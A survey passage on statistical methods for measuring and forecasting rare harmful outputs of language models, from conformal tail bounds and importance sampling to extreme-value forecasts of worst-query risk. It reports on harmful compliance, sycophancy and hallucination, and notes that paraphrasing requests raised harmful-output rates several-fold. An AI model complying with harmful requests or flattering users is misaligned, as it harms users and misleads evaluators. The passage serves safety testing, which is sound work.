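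A developer can also use these bounds to choose between several systems if she divides the 5% allowance among them. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25%, and the zero-failure bound only doubles, from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

*Prompt Risk Control* brought the approach to language models. Its main experiment compared 20 standing instructions for a chatbot based on Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11.3 billion parameters. The researchers tested each instruction on 3,500 user queries and scored the replies with Detoxify, a program that rates the toxicity of text. They kept the instructions for which they could be 95% confident that the 92.5th percentile of toxicity was at most 0.05, then picked the one with the most helpful replies. The most helpful instruction overall was a different one, and it broke the toxicity limit on new queries. In its reply at the 92.5th percentile, the chatbot suggested a bomb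 to someone who asked how to sabotage a roller coaster. With the instruction the researchers picked, the chatbot refused that request.

The limit in this experiment is lenient, since it allows one reply in 13 to exceed the threshold. The 3,500 queries could have supported a bound up to the 99.8th percentile, even after correcting for 20 candidates.

### Conformal tail risk control

All these bounds assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, a test in which it finds none bounds the true failure rate at $3.75/n$ instead of $3/n$, and the developer may not know the judge's detection rate. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* addresses this problem by treating human ratings as the truth and using a machine's scores only as a filter.

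Each reply $y$ has a disutility score $r(y)$, which people assign and which measures how bad the reply is. It also has a machine score $r_m(y)$, which is cheap but may disagree with the human one. For each of $n$ sample prompts, the developer generates a set of candidate replies $C(x)$ and has people rate them all. She then considers a threshold $\lambda$ on the machine score and discards every candidate that reaches it. The loss for the prompt is the worst human rating among the replies that remain:

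$$r_\lambda(x) = \max\{r(y) : y \in C(x),\; r_m(y) < \lambda\}.$$

If no replies remain, the system declines to answer and the loss is zero. Raising the threshold lets more replies through, so the loss cannot fall.

To estimate the tail mean for a given threshold, the developer sorts the $n$ losses and averages those past the cut-off. This is an example of an L-statistic, a weighted average of ordered values. For large samples, its error is approximately normal, so she can add a margin for sampling error. With a cut-off at level $\beta$, the 95% upper bound is

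$$\hat R^+(\lambda) = \hat R(\lambda) + 1.645\,\frac{s}{(1-\beta)\sqrt n},$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the estimated tail mean and $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses after raising all those below the cut-off to the cut-off value. Suppose the worst 100 of 1,000 losses average 0.20 and $s$ is 0.06. The margin is 0.03, so the bound is 0.23. A threshold with this bound would pass if the developer's limit were 0.25. She chooses the highest threshold for which it and all lower ones pass. In deployment, the system samples replies until one has a machine score below the threshold.

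The method guarantees with 95% confidence that the tail mean of the human ratings stays within the limit. This requires no assumption about the language model or the quality of the machine score. A poor machine score slows the system, because it must reject more replies, but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The theorem for the L-statistic covers only the limit as $n$ grows, although the paper's introduction describes the guarantee as valid for finite samples. The paper also tests versions that do hold for finite samples, based on Berk–Jones floors and on a uniform margin like that of Kolmogorov–Smirnov.

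The experiments used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead models into toxic language. Llama 2 7B, an open model, wrote 40 continuations of each prompt, and a filter for quality and variety kept at most 32. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, rated the continuations instead of people. Versions of Detoxify retrained on skewed data served as the machine raters, and their scores had rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the original's. The researchers tuned the threshold on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the other 40%, with limits between 0.15 and 0.35 on the mean of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of scores.

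All three versions kept the average tail mean within the limit on the test prompts. The L-statistic version came closest to the limit and so rejected the fewest replies, and its advantage was larger further into the tail. Better agreement between the two scores reduced the number of replies the system had to sample. But these averages come from only 15 random splits (three for Berk–Jones), which is too few to check a 95% guarantee. A method that kept to the limit only 90% of the time would still have a 21% chance of keeping to it in all 15 trials, if the trials were independent.

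Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, ran a more demanding check with 1,000 trials on each of three image and text classification tasks. They tuned on 200 examples and required 90% confidence that the mean of the worst 20% of losses would be at most 0.4. The L-statistic version met this limit in 84% of trials on every task, short of the required 90%. The order-statistic and Berk–Jones methods always met it but were extremely cautious, with actual tail means of roughly 0.03 to 0.08.

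Shi and colleagues propose a method between these extremes. The 200 sorted losses divide the scale into 201 bins, and before anyone sees the data, every way of distributing a batch of future losses among the bins is equally likely. The method places each future loss at the top of its bin, computes the tail mean for many random arrangements and uses the 90th percentile of those means as the bound. It met the limit in 93% to 96% of trials, and the tail means were on average about 0.08 to 0.14 away from it. They haven't tested the method on language-model outputs.

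The shortfall at 200 examples matters for much larger tests too, because the worst 1% of 4,000 examples contains 40 losses, the same number as the worst 20% of 200. A developer estimating the mean loss in the worst 1% should therefore be wary of the L-statistic margin even with thousands of prompts.

### Inputs unlike those tested

None of these guarantees covers inputs from a different population. In another experiment, *Prompt Risk Control* used ordinary chatbot queries to bound the median toxicity of replies, then tested the bound on queries that people had written to provoke harmful replies. The actual median was 0.00083, which exceeded the bound of 0.00078. The excess is small, but a median is much easier to bound than a tail.

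The researchers could correct the bound because they had 38,961 of the hostile queries, though without scores for the replies. They trained a classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of query was in the hostile set, resampled 40,000 scored ordinary queries to match, and widened the result to allow for classifier errors. The new bound, 0.0154, held but was almost 19 times the actual median. The correction also relies on the same query drawing equally toxic replies in both settings, and it does not cover attacks that appear in neither set.

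### Quantiles beyond the sample

With $n$ independent tests, no method that works for every distribution can give a useful 95% upper bound on quantiles above the level $1-3/n$. For 1,000 tests, that is the 99.7th percentile. Scores above that level may not appear in the test, yet they can make up most of a tail mean. Suppose all 1,000 outputs score 0 on a severity scale from 0 to 1. A system that scores 1 in 0.3% of cases has a 5% chance of producing this result, and the mean of its worst 1% is 0.3. So a valid bound can't be lower than about 0.3, even though every tested output was harmless. Lowering it to 0.01 would take 30,000 harmless outputs. If the severity scale has no upper limit, no number of tests gives a finite bound on the tail mean. The L-statistic formula would give a bound of 0 on the same 1,000 scores because identical scores have no spread. However, its theorem assumes continuous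 scores, so it doesn't apply here.

Williams and colleagues analysed 1.3 million simulated conversations. If a behaviour never appeared in that many conversations, its rate could still be as high as 2.3 in a million. To bound the 99.9999th percentile, a developer must either run three million tests or assume something about the shape of the tail and extrapolate.

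## Measuring how often one prompt produces a rare output

A test with no failures can bound a failure rate, but an estimate needs failures to count. If a prompt produces the behaviour with probability $p$, then $n$ outputs contain about $np$ cases. The standard error of the measured rate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 cases, or $100/p$ outputs. That is a million outputs for a per-prompt risk of one in 10,000, and 100 billion for a risk of one in a billion. The 100 billion figure also appears in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 outputs per request, which gives a relative error of about 100% at a risk of one in 10,000. Reducing that to 10% for all 313 of their requests would take 313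 million outputs from each model.

Researchers have looked for several years for estimates that take less computation. Boyd and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive querying for autoregressive neural sequence models*, estimated the probability of events such as particular words appearing in a given order. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, then formally defined the problem of estimating very low probabilities in language models and created a benchmark for it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Using very small models, they estimated how often a random input would make one particular token the most likely next token. To get reference values, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each kind of input. They then tried two approaches that take less computation, one that searches for inputs that trigger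 the token and one that extrapolates from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). The search, a form of importance sampling, did best. They estimated the probability over random inputs, whereas most later papers estimate the per-prompt risk.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model in which the behaviour is common, then scales each one to reflect how much rarer it is in the original. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model answers the prompt with output $y$, and $Q(y)$ the second model's probability of the same output. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. With $n$ outputs from the second model, the estimate is

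$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,h(y_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}.$$

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model names a sea mammal when asked to name an animal. The only sea mammals it ever names are the walrus and the sea otter. The developer has two variants of the model that name these two animals far more often.

| Reply | Original model | Variant A | Weight with A | Variant B | Weight with B |
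|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walrus | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| Sea otter | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 | 49.9% | 0.0004 |
| Any other animal | 99.9% | 50% | not needed | 50% | not needed |

The true rate is 0.1%. A hundred replies from variant A contain about 50 sea mammals, each with a weight of 0.002. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by the 100 replies gives 0.001, or 0.1%. The typical error is 10% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need 100,000 replies to be as accurate.

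The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals the true rate. The variant produces output $y$ with probability $Q(y)$, and the weight divides by the same $Q(y)$, so the two cancel:

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y) = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y) = p.$$

This works for any variant that gives some probability to every output that could show the behaviour in the original model. But an unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in nearly every run. Variant B names sea mammals as often as variant A does, but almost never names the walrus, which accounts for four-fifths of the true rate. In 90% of runs of 100 replies, no walrus appears and the estimate is about 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the other runs, one walrus appears, and its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to about 0.82%, about eight times the true rate.

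Repeating the run a few times may not reveal the problem, since most runs give the same wrong answer. Ten thousand plain samples probably would, because they would contain about ten sea mammals instead of the two predicted by the estimate.

Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error of importance sampling into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the share of the variant's outputs that show the behaviour, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two models divide their probability among those outputs. Both variants have an $r$ of 0.5, but $\chi^2$ is 0 for variant A and 319 for variant B. Variant B therefore needs about 64,000 replies for a 10% error, nearly as many as plain sampling.

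Uneven weights are hard to avoid with long replies, because a reply's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If each token of a 200-token reply is 5% more likely under the original model than under the variant, the reply's weight is about 17,000.

### Choosing a variant close to the original

An ideal variant would produce only outputs that show the behaviour, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal $p$, and one sample would be enough. Sampling directly from that distribution is impractical, so Angell and colleagues look for the nearest substitute. They make a family of variants of the original model that show the behaviour more often. The variants differ in how strongly they depart from the original, how much of the original's probabilities they blend into their own, and how early in a reply generation switches to the original.

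To choose among these variants, the researchers use the cross-entropy method. They draw outputs from a random assortment of variants, keep those that show the behaviour, and weight each one by how much likelier it is under the original model than under the assortment. They then pick the variant $Q_\phi$ that gives the largest value of

$$\sum_i w_i\,h(y_i)\,\log Q_\phi(y_i).$$

A variant that gives a tiny probability to a common route to the behaviour gets a low value, because the logarithm of that probability is a large negative number. Variant B would get a lower value than variant A for this reason, if the assortment had produced some walruses. The same outputs can be used to assess every candidate, so trying another one requires no new samples. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of their requests to choose one variant for each model, then applied it to all the requests.

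With 1,000 outputs per request, most of their estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The check is weak at that probability, though, because 10,000 plain samples contain only about one rare output on average. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no rare outputs. For one request to Phi-4, the method gave a risk of five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm.

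A test on reworded requests provides better evidence that the estimates are informative. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to bypass safety training. The estimated risk could change by several orders of magnitude from one wording to another. For 100 of the requests, they then drew 100 plain samples for the original wording and 100 for the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A per-prompt risk therefore applies only to the exact wording of the prompt.

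The researchers also estimated two kinds of misbehaviour that innocent questions can cause: sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users to please them, and hallucination, in which it makes up facts. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 20 leading questions for each behaviour, including one about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination. However, the researchers chose questions that produced the behaviour often enough that they could check the results with plain sampling. They have not shown how well importance sampling works on typical prompts, for which the risk is negligible.

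Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internal parameters to make the variants, so outsiders can't use it to test a closed commercial model. The 10- to 20-fold reduction counts only samples, not the compute needed to choose the variant and calculate the original model's probability for each reply.

### Training a variant for much rarer events

The cross-entropy method needs some outputs that show the behaviour, and for extremely rare events even the variants may produce none. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model until the event becomes common, a method they call iterative unalignment. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original. They adjust its strength using the effective sample size,

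$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of samples when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Once the event is common enough, they compute this only over outputs that show it, and strengthen the penalty if the result is too low. They warn that it can't detect routes the copy never takes. A run of variant B without a walrus, for example, would have perfectly even weights among its sea mammals.

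To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues needed rare events with known probabilities. They mostly used the event that a chosen token appears somewhere in a short output. They could sample ordinary outputs and, for each one, add up the model's probability of writing the token next at each position, stopping once it appeared. The average of these sums over all possible outputs is exactly the probability that the token appears at least once, and it is easy to estimate precisely from a sample even if the token never appears in it. There is no such shortcut when a judge has to read the whole reply to decide whether it is harmful.

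The tests covered more than 300 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For single tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, about one estimate in 20 was wrong by a factor of 16 or more for events rarer than one in 10 million (the 95th percentile of the error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude).

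### Extrapolating along a path between two models

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri also use a variant in which the behaviour is common, but they don't reweight its outputs. They measure how often the behaviour occurs in a series of blends between the variant and the original, then extrapolate to the original. They call this logit path extrapolation. Logits are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. At every token, the blend uses

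$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{variant}},$$

so $\alpha = 0$ is the variant and $\alpha = 1$ is the original model. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate (how often the model goes along with a harmful request) falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises, once the rate is well below 100%.

Their procedure starts near the original, at $\alpha = 0.95$, and moves towards the variant in steps of 0.05, sampling ten outputs at each step, until at least half comply. It then moves back towards the original, sampling 13 to 100 outputs per step, and stops when none comply. It estimates the original's compliance rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these compliance rates and extending it to $\alpha = 1$.

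Suppose the rate is 40% at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 4% at $\alpha = 0.6$. It falls by a factor of ten for every 0.2, so the line predicts 0.4% at 0.8 and 0.04% at 1, the original model. A small error in the measured rates can change the prediction a lot. If 8 of 100 outputs had complied at $\alpha = 0.6$ instead of 4, the prediction would be 0.32%, eight times as high. With a true rate of 4%, 8 or more would comply about 5% of the time. Using more points, as Pernice and Aranguri do, reduces this problem. But neither more points nor more outputs per point will help if the true relationship bends beyond the last measured point.

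Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with harmful requests from the public HarmBench set. They took the requests that the model never complied with in 100 outputs and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request from the group with compliance than to one from the group without. Logit path extrapolation separated the groups as well as plain sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer outputs.

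This test measured only how well the methods classified prompts, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too low would have scored just as well. Logit path extrapolation also outperformed importance sampling, but the importance sampling here drew from the variant at the far end of the path. Angell and colleagues search for a variant closer to the original because a distant one gives uneven weights. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight-line pattern is only an observation and may not hold in other settings.

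### Reaching the event in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It requires a score $s$ that shows how close an output is to the event. If the event means reaching a score of $L_K$, and $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ are levels on the way there, then

$$\Pr[s \ge L_K] = \Pr[s \ge L_1]\,\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr[s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}].$$

The tester draws a set of samples and sets the first level so that, say, the top tenth reach it. She discards the rest, copies the survivors to restore the original number, and makes small random changes to the copies while keeping them above the level. She then sets the next level and repeats. A one-in-a-million event takes six stages of one in ten. If the samples at each stage were independent, a 10% error would require about 5,400 per stage, or 32,000 in all. Plain sampling would require 100 million.

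In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem, where the inputs are random and the event is a particular next token. They work on the model's activations just before it picks a token, because activations, unlike words, can change gradually. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. They tested models with one, two and four layers on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

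Searching for inputs often found no trigger for the rarest tokens, so it gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's activation-based method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method scored best because it tends to overestimate. That bias might suit a developer who is screening for catastrophic failures and can tolerate false alarms.

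Splitting is unbiased in theory, but this version is biased because it draws activations from a distribution fitted to real ones. Some of the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

Weighted ensemble sampling also works in stages, but every token comes from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many replies to the same prompt and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they sort the partial replies into bins by how likely each seems to lead to the rare event. They then copy replies in sparse bins and drop some from crowded ones, so that each bin holds about the same number.

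For example, suppose 98 of 100 partial replies look ordinary and two look promising, and each starts with a weight of 0.01. After the sorting, there are 50 of each kind. The ordinary replies share a total weight of 0.98, and the promising ones share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five of the promising replies and none of the others go on to show the behaviour, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Poorly chosen bins make the estimate less precise, but no choice of bins biases it, because every bin keeps its total weight.

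Liu and colleagues tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using a classifier to identify toxic ones. For one prompt, about a million plain samples had included only 13 toxic stories, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The best bins used the model's activations early in the story and the toxicity score later. With these bins, 40 runs of 14,336 samples each gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000. The standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the estimate. Plain sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of 2.9 in 100,000 and would need about twice as many samples to match the method's precision. With bins based on the toxicity score alone, the method needed 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision, and with random bins it needed 5.6 times as many.

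Liu and colleagues ran two other methods on the same prompt: the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to guide partial replies towards the event. Their estimates had standard deviations of 3.7 and 4.3 in 100,000, both worse than plain sampling would have given. One prompt on a tiny model doesn't refute the savings that Angell and colleagues report, but it shows that their method doesn't always achieve them.

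The weighted ensemble also did better in tests on Llama-3.1-8B with harmful requests. But two of the three categories in the main comparison had rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, high enough that plain sampling with the same 1,024 outputs would have been about as precise.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted, then reused their existing samples. At the lowest threshold, the two rival methods' estimates were about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. The weighted ensemble's estimates were within 2% with bins based on activations and within about 14% with bins based on the score alone. Reusing samples this way could save developers a lot of repeated testing when they revise their list of harmful behaviours.

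Markov chain methods start from a complete output and change it repeatedly, accepting or rejecting each change so that the outputs gradually come to follow a chosen distribution. In *Rare event analysis of large language models*, Dorman and colleagues (2026) use distributions that favour outputs with extreme scores to different degrees, then combine the samples to recover the original probabilities. They tested this with a small story-writing model, mainly on measures such as readability. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it produced no cases of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They suggest that small changes to a text seldom lead from one way of producing the event to a very different one.

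### Access, bias and cost

| Method | Access needed | Bias | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Outputs only | None | $100/p$ samples for a 10% error |
| Importance sampling with a chosen variant | Model parameters | None on average, but usually too low if the variant misses a common route | 10 to 20 times fewer samples at about one in 10,000 |
| Iterative unalignment | Model parameters and further training | Same as above | Over 800 times as efficient for single tokens rarer than one in 10 million |
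| Logit path extrapolation | Logits of the model and a variant | Wrong if the line bends | Up to 30 times fewer outputs for classifying prompts |
| Multilevel splitting on activations | Model activations | Depends on the fitted distribution | More computation than the older activation-based method |
| Weighted ensemble | Ability to continue partial replies; activations for the best bins | None | About half as many samples with good bins, more than plain sampling with poor ones |
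| Markov chain sampling | A graded score and repeated changes to outputs | Present until the chain has run long enough | No cases found below about one in 100,000 in one comparison |

The savings in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because each comes from a different test. The largest saving is for single tokens appearing in short outputs of small models. For harmful replies that only a judge can identify, the estimates have been checked against plain sampling down to about one in 100,000. For rarer replies, a developer has to trust that her variant, line or bins have not missed a common route to the failure. She can repeat the estimate with a second, very different variant. A large disagreement would show that at least one of the estimates is wrong, but the estimates would agree if both variants missed the same route.

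## Forecasting the riskiest inputs in deployment from a small evaluation

A developer who knows the risk of each of 1,000 prompts still has to extrapolate to forecast how risky the worst of the next 100,000 will be. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and far tails, limits which shapes she can assume for the tail.

### Three shapes for a maximum

Suppose someone draws many large batches of scores from the same distribution and records the highest score in each. The extreme value theorem describes the distribution of these maxima. If that distribution approaches a fixed shape as the batches grow, apart from a shift and a change of scale, the shape must be one of three. The central limit theorem is the counterpart for averages, which tend towards a bell curve. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified the three shapes in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko completed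 the proof in 1943.

One formula covers all three. After the shift and rescaling, the probability that the maximum is no higher than $x$ tends to

$$G_\gamma(x) = \exp\left\{-(1+\gamma x)^{-1/\gamma}\right\}, \qquad 1+\gamma x > 0.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the shape of the limit distribution. If $\gamma$ is positive, the tail is heavy and the limit is a Fréchet distribution. If $\gamma$ is negative, the scores have an upper bound and the limit is a Weibull distribution. If $\gamma = 0$, the formula becomes $\exp(-e^{-x})$, the Gumbel distribution, which is the limit for many light-tailed distributions, including the normal and the exponential.

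The same theory gives a rule for quantiles beyond the data, which Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, set out in their review of the field. If $u$ is the quantile at a high level $p_0$ and $\sigma$ measures how far scores spread beyond it, then for any higher level $p$,

$$Q(p) \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}\right)^{\gamma} - 1\right].$$

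At $\gamma = 0$, the quantile is $u + \sigma\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}$, so it rises by the same amount each time the event becomes ten times rarer. The steps grow if $\gamma$ is positive and shrink if it is negative. For example, if the 99th percentile of a score is 10 and the 99.9th is 12, the predicted 99.99th percentile is 14 when $\gamma = 0$, higher when $\gamma$ is positive, and lower when it is negative.

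| Shape | 99th percentile | 99.9th | 99.99th | 99.999th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail, $\gamma = 0.3$ | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Gumbel, $\gamma = 0$ | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Ceiling, $\gamma = -0.3$ | 10 | 12 | 13 | 13.5 |

All three rows agree with her measurements but soon diverge beyond them. She could estimate $\gamma$ from the highest scores, but with only ten of them the usual estimate has a standard error of about 0.3, too large to tell the rows apart reliably.

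### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues avoid estimating $\gamma$ by assuming that it is zero. They can't sensibly do this for the per-prompt risk itself, which has a ceiling of 1, so they convert each risk $p$ into a score with no upper limit:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

A risk of one in a million has a score of −2.6, a risk of 50% has a score of 0.37, and a risk of 99% has a score of 4.6. The forecast then takes five steps:

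1. Measure the per-prompt risk of each of the $m$ evaluation prompts and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Give the $i$-th highest a survival share $S$ of $i/(m+1)$, so that the top score among 1,000 prompts counts as roughly one in 1,000.
3. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, to the ten points by least squares. The slope $a$ is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
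4. For a deployment of $n$ prompts, set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score: $Q_\psi(n) = -(\ln n + b)/a$. (The paper prints $\ln n - b$, a sign error.)
5. Convert the score back into a risk: $Q_p(n) = \exp\left(-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}\right)$.

Jones and colleagues don't give the formula for the survival shares. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) inferred the formula in step 2 from the plotted points. Since only the ten highest risks are used, a developer who measures risk by repeated sampling can stop sampling early on prompts that have no chance of making the top ten.

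The line is straight because of how the Gumbel distribution behaves at high scores. With location $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$, its survival function is

$$S(\psi) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\sigma}\right).$$

At high scores, $e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\sigma}$ is tiny, and $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$ is almost exactly $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Therefore

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx -\frac{\psi}{\sigma} + \frac{\mu}{\sigma},$$

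a line with slope $a = -1/\sigma$ and intercept $b = \mu/\sigma$.

Only the maxima of the scores need to follow a Gumbel distribution, not the scores themselves. The chance that $N$ prompts all score below $\psi$ is $(1-S(\psi))^N$, or about $e^{-N S(\psi)}$. If this is close to a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu_N$ and scale $\sigma$, then $N S(\psi) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu_N)/\sigma}$, so $\log S(\psi)$ is approximately a straight line in $\psi$. This shows only that the line is straight near the score that one prompt in $N$ reaches. The forecast also needs the slope to stay the same from the evaluation to the deployment, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. For example, the maxima of normally distributed scores tend to a Gumbel distribution, but the log survival curve of the scores keeps bending downwards.

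Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel shape by analogy. When developers train language models with more computation, the logarithm of the average loss tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of the computation. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability. Drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is a crude form of optimisation, so $-\ln(-\ln p)$ for the riskiest prompt might likewise rise linearly with $\ln n$. This analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel shape, but only the experiments can show whether it fits.

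### A worked forecast

Steps 4 and 5 together imply a power law,

$$-\ln Q_p(n) = C\,n^{-\sigma},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore divides $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose the 1-in-100 prompt has a risk of 0.000001 and the 1-in-1,000 prompt has a risk of 0.0001. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.21, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast keeps dividing by 1.5.

| Prompt | $-\ln p$ | Score | Per-prompt risk |
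|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.73 | −1.00 | 0.065 |

Both measured risks are tiny, yet the riskiest prompt in a deployment of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the 1-in-1,000 prompt had a risk of 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt would be 0.039 instead of 0.017. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but the forecast still depends on which prompts happen to be sampled. There is about a 10% chance that the riskiest of 1,000 evaluation prompts is so risky that fewer than one in 10,000 prompts match it.

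The forecast quantiles yield three measures of deployment risk. One is the worst-query risk, $Q_p(n)$, which is 0.017 here for 100,000 prompts. Even with a perfect line, the riskiest prompt's actual risk would depend on which prompts arrive. In this example, it would lie between 0.007 and 0.088 in 90% of deployments.

Jones and colleagues define the behaviour frequency as the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a threshold. They calculate it as $1/n'$, where $n'$ is the value at which $Q_p(n')$ equals the threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 2.6 million has a risk above 10%, and one in 2.4 billion has a risk above 50%.

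To estimate the aggregate risk, they simulate the deployment by drawing a random quantile level for each of the $n$ prompts and looking up the risk at that level. They use the measured risks for levels below $1-1/m$ and the line for higher ones. They then compute the chance that at least one output shows the behaviour. In the example, the aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts is about 12%, seven times the worst-query risk, because many prompts with smaller risks add to it.

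### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries intended to draw out the answer. The researchers removed queries that already contained the key word of the answer and split the rest into an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 queries and a deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000. For aggregate risk, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

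Measuring the risk of so many queries by repeated sampling would have taken a great deal of compute. In most tests, the researchers therefore fixed one harmful sentence per question and computed the model's probability of writing exactly that sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. For the behaviour frequency, they used the probability of the key word, given the query and the start of the sentence.

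The table compares the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all $m$ scores and calculates the expected maximum of $n$ draws from it. (If the score is normally distributed, $-\ln p$ is log-normal.) The baseline therefore predicts the extreme queries mostly from ordinary ones. The errors are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is ten times too high or too low.

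| Quantity | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For the harmful sentences, the Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was too low 34% of the time and the log-normal forecast 72% of the time. An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate, which is the safer error. The bias grew as the researchers forecast further ahead.

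The Gumbel-tail method's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline's error barely changed. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the baseline was slightly more accurate than the Gumbel-tail method. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores. These are the top 10% of 100 queries but the top 1% of 1,000, so the line from the larger set describes the real tail better.

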